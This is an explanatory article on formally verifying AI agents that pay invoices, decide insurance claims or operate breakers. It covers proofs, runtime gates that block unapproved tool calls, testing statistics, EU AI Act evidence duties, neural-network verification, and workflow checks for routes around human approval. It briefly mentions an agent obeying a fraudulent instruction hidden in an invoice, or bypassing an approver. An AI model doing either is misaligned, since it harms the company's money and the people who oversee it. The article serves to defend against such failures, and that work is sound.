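# Formal verification of AI agents in payments, insurance claims and critical infrastructure

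## What formal verification is and what an AI agent changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or a search exhaustive enough to count as one, to establish that a system satisfies a stated property in every case that a model of the system covers. Testing checks only the cases that a tester runs. Computer scientists were writing proofs for programs in the 1970s, and engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have used formal methods on storage and database services since 2011.

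An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that decides which actions to take, and in what order, to complete a task. A chatbot's mistake produces a wrong answer, but an agent with access to a bank account can make a wrong payment, and the money may not be recoverable. This is why people have started to ask for proof about agents, and why it matters what such a proof would cover.

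### An agent reads an invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An invoice for $3,800 of cloud services arrives. The agent reads it, asks a manager for approval, and pays. Each request the agent makes to a piece of software is a tool call. The calls in this example are `read_invoice`, `request_approval` and `pay`, the last with an amount and an account number. The recorded sequence of tool calls and their results is the trace. The model may produce pages of reasoning between calls, but Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that this reasoning has external effects only through the calls. Anyone who wants to stop a bad payment can therefore concentrate on the trace.

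The company's policy is its rules in ordinary language: pay only invoices that a manager has approved, at most $5,000 each and $25,000 a month. A specification is the precise, machine-checkable version of those rules. A gate is a deterministic program between the agent and its tools that checks each tool call against the specification and allows or refuses it before it runs.

The amounts come from a worked example in *Provable Compliance* (2026), which describes a protocol for authorising transactions. In the example, a procurement agent holds a credential that lets it review invoices and propose payments, but the system rejects that credential as authority to pay. Paying the $3,800 requires a separate check to confirm the exact transaction and its scope, as well as a one-time authorisation. A mechanism simpler than the agent therefore decides whether a proposed payment goes ahead.

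### What a proof establishes

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defined a formal proof as one detailed enough, and written in a precise enough system, for a computer to check. Such a proof always establishes that every behaviour of a particular model satisfies a particular property, given certain assumptions.

For the invoice agent, the model might describe the gate, the three tools and the monthly total. The property might be that no payment precedes approval. The assumptions would include that approval records are genuine and that the agent can reach the bank only through the gate. The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the proof to mean anything, such as the approvals database or the bank's own software. Phoenix warns in *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, a practitioner's guide, that the proof is worthless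 if the model diverges from the code that actually runs. This warning applies to every method below.

A test result, by contrast, covers only the runs tested. If an agent handled 500 sample invoices and never paid without approval, that may be very good evidence about the next run, but some odd sequence of events might still lead to an unapproved payment.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, an article that AWS engineers published in 2015, shows how odd such a sequence can be. One engineer had designed the fault-tolerance mechanisms of DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. He tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also stress-tested it for long periods on real hardware and wrote informal proofs, which caught several early bugs. Then he spent a couple of weeks describing the design in TLA+,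 a formal specification language, and ran an exhaustive checker on it. The checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest version took 35 high-level steps, and design reviews, code reviews and all of the testing had missed it.

This is the engineers' own account of a method they like, and it concerns the design, not the production code. For one part of the algorithm, they say the check covered an instance of the system large enough to give high confidence, which is a weaker claim than covering every size. Still, it seems unlikely that more testing would have found that bug.

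### Three methods

**Model checking** explores every state that a model can reach. For one invoice, three yes-or-no facts are enough: read, approved, paid.

```
pay may run only when approved = true
reachable: paid = true, approved = false?   no (4 states explored)
```

Three facts allow eight combinations, but if approval requires a read invoice and payment requires approval, only four can occur, and none includes an unapproved payment. If `pay` requires only that the invoice has been read, the checker returns a counterexample showing the exact steps to the bad state, `read_invoice` and then `pay`. The method scales poorly because the number of states grows exponentially as facts and steps are added. This is why the AWS engineers checked an abstract design of a few hundred lines instead of the code.

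**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving** decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. A programmer might mistakenly write the spending rule so that it compares the month's total with the limit before adding the new payment.

```
allowed = approved and amount ≤ 5000 and spent ≤ 25000
allowed and spent + amount > 25000?   yes: spent = 24000, amount = 3800
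```

The solver has found an overspend of $2,800 that the rule permits. Once the programmer corrects the last condition to `spent + amount ≤ 25000`, the same query has no solution, which means that no possible amount can cause an overspend. Phoenix uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, in the same way to check whether any agent could delete data without the user's approval. He notes that the TLA+ checker covers all possible executions, while Z3 covers all possible inputs at one point in time. A solver can also return "unknown", which neither proves nor disproves the property being checked.

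In **interactive theorem proving**, a person constructs a proof and a program checks every step. The goal is usually to prove an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step of the system preserves. L denotes the monthly limit, whatever its value.

```
start: spent = 0, so spent ≤ L
step:  the gate allows a payment only if spent + amount ≤ L, so the new total is ≤ L
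```

Those two lines cover any limit and any number of payments, whereas a state-by-state search would need a bound on both. Lamport used the same method for his own example, in which one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes them out. He showed that the number of messages in the buffer starts between 0 and b and that no step by either process can push it outside that range.

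Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are theorem provers of this kind. Dafny is a programming language in which the proof is written alongside the code and an SMT solver handles much of the routine proof work, so the methods overlap. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes a use of Dafny similar to the invoice gate. The team behind Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, proved security properties of an implementation in Dafny. The production version is written in Rust, and the team tests its behaviour against the Dafny version, so even in this prominent case the evidence that the running program matches the proved one comes partly from tests.

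### Safety, liveness and a rule in symbols

Lamport divided the properties one might want to prove into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment being made before approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every invoice getting a decision.

The payment rule in symbols is

¬pay **W** approved

The formula means that no payment takes place unless approval has taken place first. The sign ¬ means "not", and **W** is the operator "weak until". The statement p **W** q holds if p stays true until q becomes true, or if p stays true forever. The formula follows the template "S precedes P" from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common rules in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for order in time. The strong version of "until" also requires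 that approval does arrive, so an agent would break the rule whenever a manager turned an invoice down.

Even this short formula permits an unapproved payment. If the manager approves invoice A and the agent then pays A and B, the trace satisfies the formula because an approval came before both payments. To fix this, we can require the condition separately for each invoice i: ¬pay(i) **W** approved(i). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adopts a richer temporal logic partly because it can range over data in this way. The paper's main finding is that the value of such checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express. For example, nobody can check the corrected rule if the log leaves out invoice numbers.

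Real payment rules usually include a condition as well. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) specifies a payment interface in which a transfer may exceed the default limit only if a tamper-proof log of earlier events contains the user's explicit approval.

The liveness rule uses two more operators, **G** for "always" and **F** for "eventually":

**G**(received → **F** decided)

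A rule can require an agent to eventually make a decision on every invoice it receives. Such rules are needed because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as noted in the newsletter Computer Things. For example, an agent that never pays anyone never makes an unapproved payment.

The distinction also determines what a gate can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism which watches a system's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism can use only the past steps and the proposed one, so it must be able to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A gate can therefore block an unapproved payment, but it can't enforce a rule that every invoice is eventually decided, because an undecided invoice might still be decided later.

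Schneider's example of an enforceable rule forbids sending messages after reading a file, and a two-state machine can enforce it. The invoice rule also needs two states. In the "not yet approved" state, the machine has no transition for `pay`, so it rejects the call. An approval moves it to a state that permits `pay`.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule, because an observer can see when five days have passed without a decision. A gate can then flag the late invoice, but it cannot produce the missing decision by refusing a tool call. For rules with no deadline, Xiao and colleagues keep the obligation pending while the agent works and record a failure if the session ends without the response.

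### What agents change

A conventional accounting program follows steps that its programmers wrote and a verifier can read, whereas an AI agent generates its steps through a statistical process. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note that the same prompt can produce different sequences of actions on different runs. They also note that a language model picks each piece of text from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so a verifier cannot search everything it might write.

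One way round this is to model the agent as a component that may propose any tool call at any moment, and then prove that the property holds regardless. The four-state check above did this, since it didn't depend on why the agent wanted to pay. It covers both an agent that has misread the invoice and one that has obeyed a fraudulent instruction hidden in the text. Firecracker, the AWS software that runs customers' virtual machines on shared hardware, is a precedent. Brooker and Desai report proofs that key properties of its security boundary hold whatever the untrusted guest does. This approach gives no assurance that the agent does its job well, and proofs about the neural network itself are far harder to get.

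Natural language also causes problems. The company's policy, the agent's task and most of the invoice are in English, and somebody has to decide what "approved" means before a program can test for it, including whether an approval still counts if the amount changes afterwards. In *Provable Compliance*, a payment file that needs two approvers goes ahead only when both approvals refer to the same digest, a short code computed from the exact contents of the transaction. The phrase "two managers must approve" doesn't specify that check. Translations of rules into logic go wrong often enough to be a research problem of their own.

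An agent also begins a run without a complete plan, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Methods that analyse a complete workflow in advance therefore have none to analyse. Dantas and colleagues found no study that gives sound guarantees before execution for plans that an agent assembles as it goes.

Much of the checking has to happen during the run, and it has to consider what happened before each call. A call to `pay` for $3,800 looks the same whether or not a manager approved it; only the earlier part of the trace differs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that most defences that come with tool-using agents are rules about individual calls or prompts. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also checks the history. It finds a proposed call non-compliant if the specification requires an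 earlier authentication call and the agent never made one, then constrains the model to produce a compliant response.

### Specification, verification, enforcement

Dantas and colleagues divide the work into three stages. Specification turns human requirements into a formal property φ. Verification checks whether the agent's plan π satisfies φ, written π ⊨ φ. This check can run before the agent acts, at each step, or afterwards on the finished trace. Enforcement is what happens when the check fails.

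For the invoice agent, specification means turning "a manager must approve" into ¬pay(i) **W** approved(i), including discovering that the version without the i was wrong. Verification covers both proving in advance that the gate never lets an unapproved payment through and the gate's own check of each call against the trace so far. Enforcement covers the gate's refusal of a call and what the agent does next. It might ask the manager again, hand the invoice to a person, or look for another way to pay.

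Each stage depends on the one before it. If the specified rule is wrong, a solver can still prove it, and a gate will then enforce it without exception. Of the 38 studies in the review, 15 concern verification, 10 enforcement and only 8 specification, even though specification comes first. The reviewers attribute this to the field's origins in formal methods, where someone else supplies the specification.

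The reviewers mainly measure enforcement by the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking the specification. An agent that pays every supplier on time but skips one required approval in ten scores 90%. If a gate blocks every payment, an agent whose job is to pay invoices scores zero.

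## Which agent decisions need proof rather than testing

Proof takes a lot of work, and most agent actions can go wrong without causing much loss. An invoice agent might choose a file name, pick the next invoice to read, and change the bank account where a supplier gets paid. Only changing the account could send $200,000 to a thief. A company therefore has to sort the agent's work by decision, meaning one type of tool call with its arguments, such as `change_payee(supplier, account)`.

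Roughly, a decision needs proof when an error would be serious and hard to undo, testing cannot show that errors are rare enough, and someone can state exactly what rule the decision must follow. The proof covers the gate that allows or blocks the agent's action, not the language model.

### What clean tests show

Suppose an agent makes a certain decision wrongly with probability p each time, independently. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we find the value at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

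(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles 500 sample invoices without making an unapproved payment, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unapproved payments is about 3/500, or 0.6%. For a company that pays 50,000 invoices a year, the test therefore does not rule out 300 unapproved payments a year.

How low p needs to be depends on the company. A company that makes a million payments a year and tolerates one payment to a wrong account every ten years needs a failure rate of at most one in 10 million. Showing this takes about 30 million test runs without a failure, equal to thirty years of the company's payments. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million runs. In general, a tester needs about three times as many failure-free runs as the number of decisions in which one failure is tolerable.

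The main obstacle to testing is checking the agent's answers, rather than computing power. If each run takes 20 seconds, a thousand copies of the agent can finish 30 million runs in a week, but people would need 500,000 hours to check them at one minute each. A program could do the checking if the rule is exact enough. In that case, the company could usually use the same program to block bad payments before they reach the bank. The exception is a program that relies on facts that arrive only later, such as a supplier's complaint.

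### The 1993 argument and the IEC 61508 bands

Engineers debated whether testing was enough for aircraft and industrial plant long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

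Such a requirement is more reasonable than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

Fixing bugs as testing finds them brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from each fix, using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the trend reached the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the mean time to the next failure rose less than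 fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours, which means even odds of surviving another t₀ hours. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it before testing starts. A proof could be one reason to believe it.

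IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts required failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026) sets out the bands in *Functional Safety*. The bands use the probability of failure on demand for a function that has to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. The table adds how much failure-free testing the 3/n rule requires to show that a function is below the upper limit of each band.

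| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Testing can plausibly demonstrate every safety integrity level (SIL) for a function that rarely acts, provided the testers can simulate realistic demands. For a function that runs continuously, testing quickly becomes impractical as the level rises, and reaching SIL 3 takes 34 years even with 100 copies running in parallel.

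A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, never to a whole system, and also determines how strict the rules on design, programming and tools are. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

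For AI agents, the bands are mostly a point of comparison. Lundteigen says the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions at all. She explains that an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data, and that engineers can't review its code as they would a conventional program's. A technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024 outlines some ways forward, and work is under way to turn it into a standard.

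### Adversaries, updates and copies

The 3/n bound applies only if real inputs resemble the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that nobody knows how to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

An adversary deliberately changes the mix of inputs an agent receives. Suppose that one invoice layout in 100 million makes the agent pay the wrong account. A test on 30 million ordinary invoices would miss it about 74% of the time. A fraudster who finds that layout will use it for every invoice he sends. If his invoices make up one in a thousand of those the company receives, the failure rate rises to one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the 95% upper bound from a test with no failures. The company needs to know whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find,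 and a random sample gives little information about either.

Strictly speaking, a model update sets n back to zero, because the 30 million runs were evidence about the old model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary bug fixes. Most reliability models of their time assumed that fixes work, but a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, the company needs about 330,000 failure-free runs a day to re-establish the bound before the next replacement.

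Some of the old evidence probably carries over, but it's hard to say how much. That would require a measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of none. By contrast, a proof that the gate blocks unapproved payments, whatever the model proposes, still holds after the update as long as the gate and the tools stay the same.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 10,000 clerks each independently misjudge one claim in a thousand, a batch of 10,000 claims contains about ten errors. If 10,000 copies of one model share a misreading that one storm in a thousand triggers, the batch from that storm contains 10,000 errors and the other batches contain none. The average is the same, but an insurer can correct ten wrong decisions far more easily than 10,000. Similar test cases also distort the statistics, because a million variants of one invoice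 template may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

A popular remedy is to have a second model check the first. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, who compares the two models to a writer and an editor and insists that they be separate systems. If each independently missed one error in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and reliability improved much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Two language models trained on much the same text probably have the same problem.

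### Sorting the decisions

A company can sort each type of decision with six questions.

1. Can a program check the rule, using facts available before the call runs? "The supplier confirmed this account by phone" is checkable once someone has logged the phone call. "The repair estimate is reasonable" isn't. Without a checkable rule, a person should decide, or, where errors are cheap, someone can review a sample of the agent's decisions afterwards.
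2. What does one error cost, and can anyone undo it? The answer determines how many failures the company can tolerate in a year or a decade.
3. How often does the agent make this decision? The tolerable number of failures divided by the number of decisions in the same period gives the target failure rate. Three divided by that target gives the number of clean runs.
4. Can testers collect that many realistic runs, with known answers, before the next model update? If so, a hard limit and testing will usually do.
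5. Can an adversary choose the inputs, or could many copies make the same mistake at once? Either possibility undermines the figure from question 3 and pushes a costly decision towards proof.
6. Is refusing safe? If it is, a gate that provably never passes a bad call is enough. If it isn't, somebody also has to work out what happens after a refusal.

A hard limit here means a cap that a programmer can check by reading the code, such as "no refund above €50". It lowers the cost of each error, so the company can tolerate more errors and needs fewer error-free test runs.

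| Decision | Main reasons | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | A fraudster may have written the request; the money is hard to recover; the rule is exact (a confirmation on record); waiting is safe | Proof |
| Pay an invoice | Frequent; the rule depends on earlier approvals and a running total, both exact | Proof |
| Pay a claim that counts towards a policy's total limit | Exact arithmetic across many claims; copies could overpay together | Proof |
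| Deny a claim because the policy had lapsed | Dates settle it; one error could repeat across thousands of customers; passing the case to a person is safe | Proof |
| Close a breaker on a line under repair | Could kill a worker; the rule is exact (no open work permit); leaving the line dead is usually safe | Proof |
| Open a breaker on a live line | Could overload other lines; limits on those lines are exact; refusing may leave a fault in place | Proof, plus separate protection |
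| Refund a customer up to €50 | Small loss; easy to correct | Hard limit and testing |
| Pay a lost-luggage claim up to €300 | Fraud is possible, but caps per claim and per customer bound the loss | Hard limit and testing |
| Adjust a pump's speed within a set band | Frequent; reversible within minutes; the band bounds the harm | Hard limit and testing |
| Decide whether a contractor finished the work on an invoice | No exact rule; the evidence is photographs and emails | Person |
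| Deny a claim because the customer was careless | "Careless" has no exact test; a wrong denial can do serious harm | Person |
| Choose which district loses power in a shortage | Competing interests and no agreed rule | Person |

Different figures would move some of these rows. If the refund cap were €50,000, for example, refunds would belong with bank details.

Claim denials appear twice because the reason for a denial matters more than the tool call that issues it. A program can check whether an accident happened while a policy was in force, and a proof can cover that check but not the accuracy of the policy database. But no program can settle whether leaving a window open was careless, whatever the rules on claim denials require.

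Opening a breaker is the hardest case because opening it and leaving it closed can both do harm, so a gate that can only refuse doesn't make the decision safe. A sensible arrangement is to leave urgent disconnections to a protection relay that works without the agent, and let the agent propose only switching that can wait.

People can review an agent's decisions only while there are few decisions to review. At the conference Oreskovic reported on, Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer at the security company SentinelOne, said that companies end up with so much work to audit that "you can't truly be accountable". He therefore expects techniques from safety-critical industries to spread into ordinary practice.

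### What the EU AI Act requires as evidence

The EU AI Act applies across sectors and places its heaviest duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists eight areas of use that can make a system high-risk, including critical infrastructure and essential services. The essential services area includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) highlights this use for actuaries. Making payments isn't one of the eight areas, but payment authorisation law sets its own requirements.

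These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation has postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

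An agent that decides insurance claims may fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and William Fry, in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, interprets them as excluding systems that insurers use solely for claims management. An agent that wrongly denied thousands of health claims could then be subject to lighter rules than one that set premiums. Combining the two jobs wouldn't let the insurer avoid the stricter rules, because Mondaq reports that under the draft, regulators would assess linked agents as a whole if their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose. It also reports that having a human involved doesn't remove the high-risk status.

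For critical infrastructure, much depends on whether the agent is a "safety component". A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, says that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is automation, performance optimisation or convenience. On that reading, an agent that opens breakers to protect people would probably count, while one that schedules pumps to save electricity might not, even though both could cause an accident. However, National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that the May draft also covered components whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. An operator would therefore be unwise to assume that an agent is exempt because its purpose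 is described as optimisation.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the main duties for high-risk systems, and none of them requires a formal proof. The provider must assess and mitigate the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, and register the system. The organisation that uses it must assign competent human oversight. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to conform. Most of these standards were still in preparation in May 2026, so it isn't yet settled what evidence will satisfy an assessor. A provider could include a proof in the technical documentation, but these duties don't favour proof over test results.

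### The case against proof

Proof is probably a waste of money for most decisions. If an agent wrongly grants one in every thousand €40 refunds, the errors cost an average of four cents per refund, so proof can save at most four cents per refund.

Businesses also handle much larger risks without formal proof. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies. An escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone has verified the work. For jobs that move a customer's money, the provider posts collateral, and an underwriter can charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent fails. This gives the customer a guarantee about her money even though nobody has guaranteed how the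 model will behave.

Testing may also work better for agents than the 1993 papers suggest. Butler and Finelli show that testing is practical for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Meeting their requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second. At a tenth of a second per test, it takes 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one a month. Many agent decisions are that infrequent. But an agent's run takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

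Another objection is that proof misses many of the mistakes an agent is likely to make. If a manager approves an invoice for goods that never arrived, the agent can pay it without breaking any proved rule. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can also contain errors. They thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed in 1993. The proofs at AWS suggest that some exist now.

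These objections seem right about refunds and pump speeds. They are much weaker for a breaker on a line under repair, where a mistake could kill a worker and no reimbursement would make up for the death. Insurance also has trouble with rare failures, because an underwriter has to know how often the agent fails. The Agentic Risk Standard paper acknowledges that accurate pricing will be the real bottleneck. Underwriters and testers both lack the data to estimate the rate of a one-in-ten-million failure that could hit every customer on the same day.

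The effort a proof requires also depends on what one tries to prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. Current tools can easily verify a twenty-line gate that compares account numbers, but not the language model behind it.

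## Choosing what to verify in an agent system

An agent system has at least four parts that one could try to verify: the language model, the workflow that fixes the order of its steps, the software that controls which data can influence which actions, and the gate that decides which tool calls are allowed. A proof about one part doesn't carry over to the others. Some of these proofs would protect a company's money much better than others.

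### The model

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. A verifier takes a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Much of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

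```
h1 = max(0, x)    h2 = max(0, −x)    y = h1 + h2
claim: if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1
```

A verifier can start by using the range of x to calculate bounds on the network's other values. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it doesn't account for the fact that h1 and h2 can't both be large. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, h2 is zero and y = x. If x is negative, h1 is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

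The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off". *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real, but no known algorithm can always find a counterexample or rule one out quickly. The paper's algorithm postpones splits for as long as it can. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that this method still takes exponential time in the worst case but works better in practice than that suggests.

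Katz and colleagues tested their verification algorithm, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, but the algorithm could skip many of them. The team proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

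Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds that are linear functions of the input and splits cases when those bounds are too loose. The 2026 benchmarks ranged from the aircraft networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, far fewer than the 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

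The size of the network matters less than the size of X, the set of inputs the proof covers. In a typical contest problem, X contains only one image and everything within a small distance ε of it. The arithmetic also belongs to the trusted base, meaning that the proof assumes it is correct. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its numbers, and Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict on inputs very close to the boundary.

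Even if the company had a verifier that could handle its language model, it would still need an X and a Y. For the aircraft, X is a range of distances, speeds and angles, so "the intruder is far away" can be defined using those numbers. The numbers that encode an invoice's text can't define whether it is legitimate, because one supplier could bill for a delivery that arrived and another could send the same text for a delivery that didn't. The inputs would be identical, so any region containing one would contain the other, and the company would have to check the warehouse to tell them apart.

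Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as a reason why nobody can verify AI at all, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every such function has the property or none does. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in 1953, and the proof relies on the halting problem. For any program P that has no access to payments, one can build a second program that runs P and then pays an unapproved invoice. The second program makes an unapproved payment exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker for unapproved payments would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

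Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always answers and is right about every program. It is still possible to prove a property of a particular program, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted classes of programs. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of operations, so an algorithm can always settle questions like the one about y, given enough time. A language model on real hardware, with a limit on the length of its input and output, is finite too. The obstacles to verifying it are the amount of computation required and the missing X and Y. Rice's theorem does matter when an agent writes and runs its own programs in a general-purpose language, because a checker that never lets an unsafe program through must then refuse some safe ones.

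### A fixed workflow

Many agents choose only some of their steps. Developers build them in frameworks such as LangGraph, where a graph determines which steps may follow each step. The model works inside the steps or picks a branch. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this graph from programs in four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

Their opening example is an agent that sorts and answers emails. A developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so urgent replies go out while normal ones stop at the draft. A tester who tried only urgent emails would miss the error, but a search of the graph finds it at once and prints the path to the dead end.

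The same kind of search can check whether the agent can pay without human approval. The tool deletes every human step from the graph and looks for a route from the start to `pay`. If it finds one, the agent can bypass the approver; otherwise, every path to a payment includes a human step.

Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, including two with dead ends and one whose agents took turns in a loop with no exit. Ten failed a requirement for human approval. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects, so the counts show that the tool can find such defects but not how common they are. The approval figure also comes from a weaker check that only looks for a human step somewhere in the graph, so the eight workflows that passed could still contain a route around that step.

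The guarantee covers every path in the graph, including paths that the model would never take. The check can therefore raise false alarms, but it misses no violation if the extracted graph matches what the framework runs and nothing alters the graph afterwards. The match can fail for LangGraph, where the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss a step called `manager_approval` and would presumably count `human_resources_lookup` as a human step.

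Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events. One of its sample rules, "Deploy approval", requires an approval between one software deployment and the next, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval doesn't violate it. A company using this rule presumably wants ¬deploy **W** approve, which means no deployment can happen before an approval.

A graph check is of little use when the agent picks its own steps. The graph then connects the model to every tool and back, so almost any sequence of tool calls is a path.

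A graph also leaves out amounts and users' roles. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify a piece of policy code instead. A language model translates a request in English into a Python function that allows or denies actions, together with conditions that the function must meet. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, then tries to prove

{pre} policy {post}

This means that if the condition "pre" holds when the function starts, the function finishes and "post" holds at the end. For invoices, "post" could be that the function returns "allow" only for an approved invoice of at most $5,000. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again. All of this happens before the agent starts work. The finished function then checks each action the agent tries to take.

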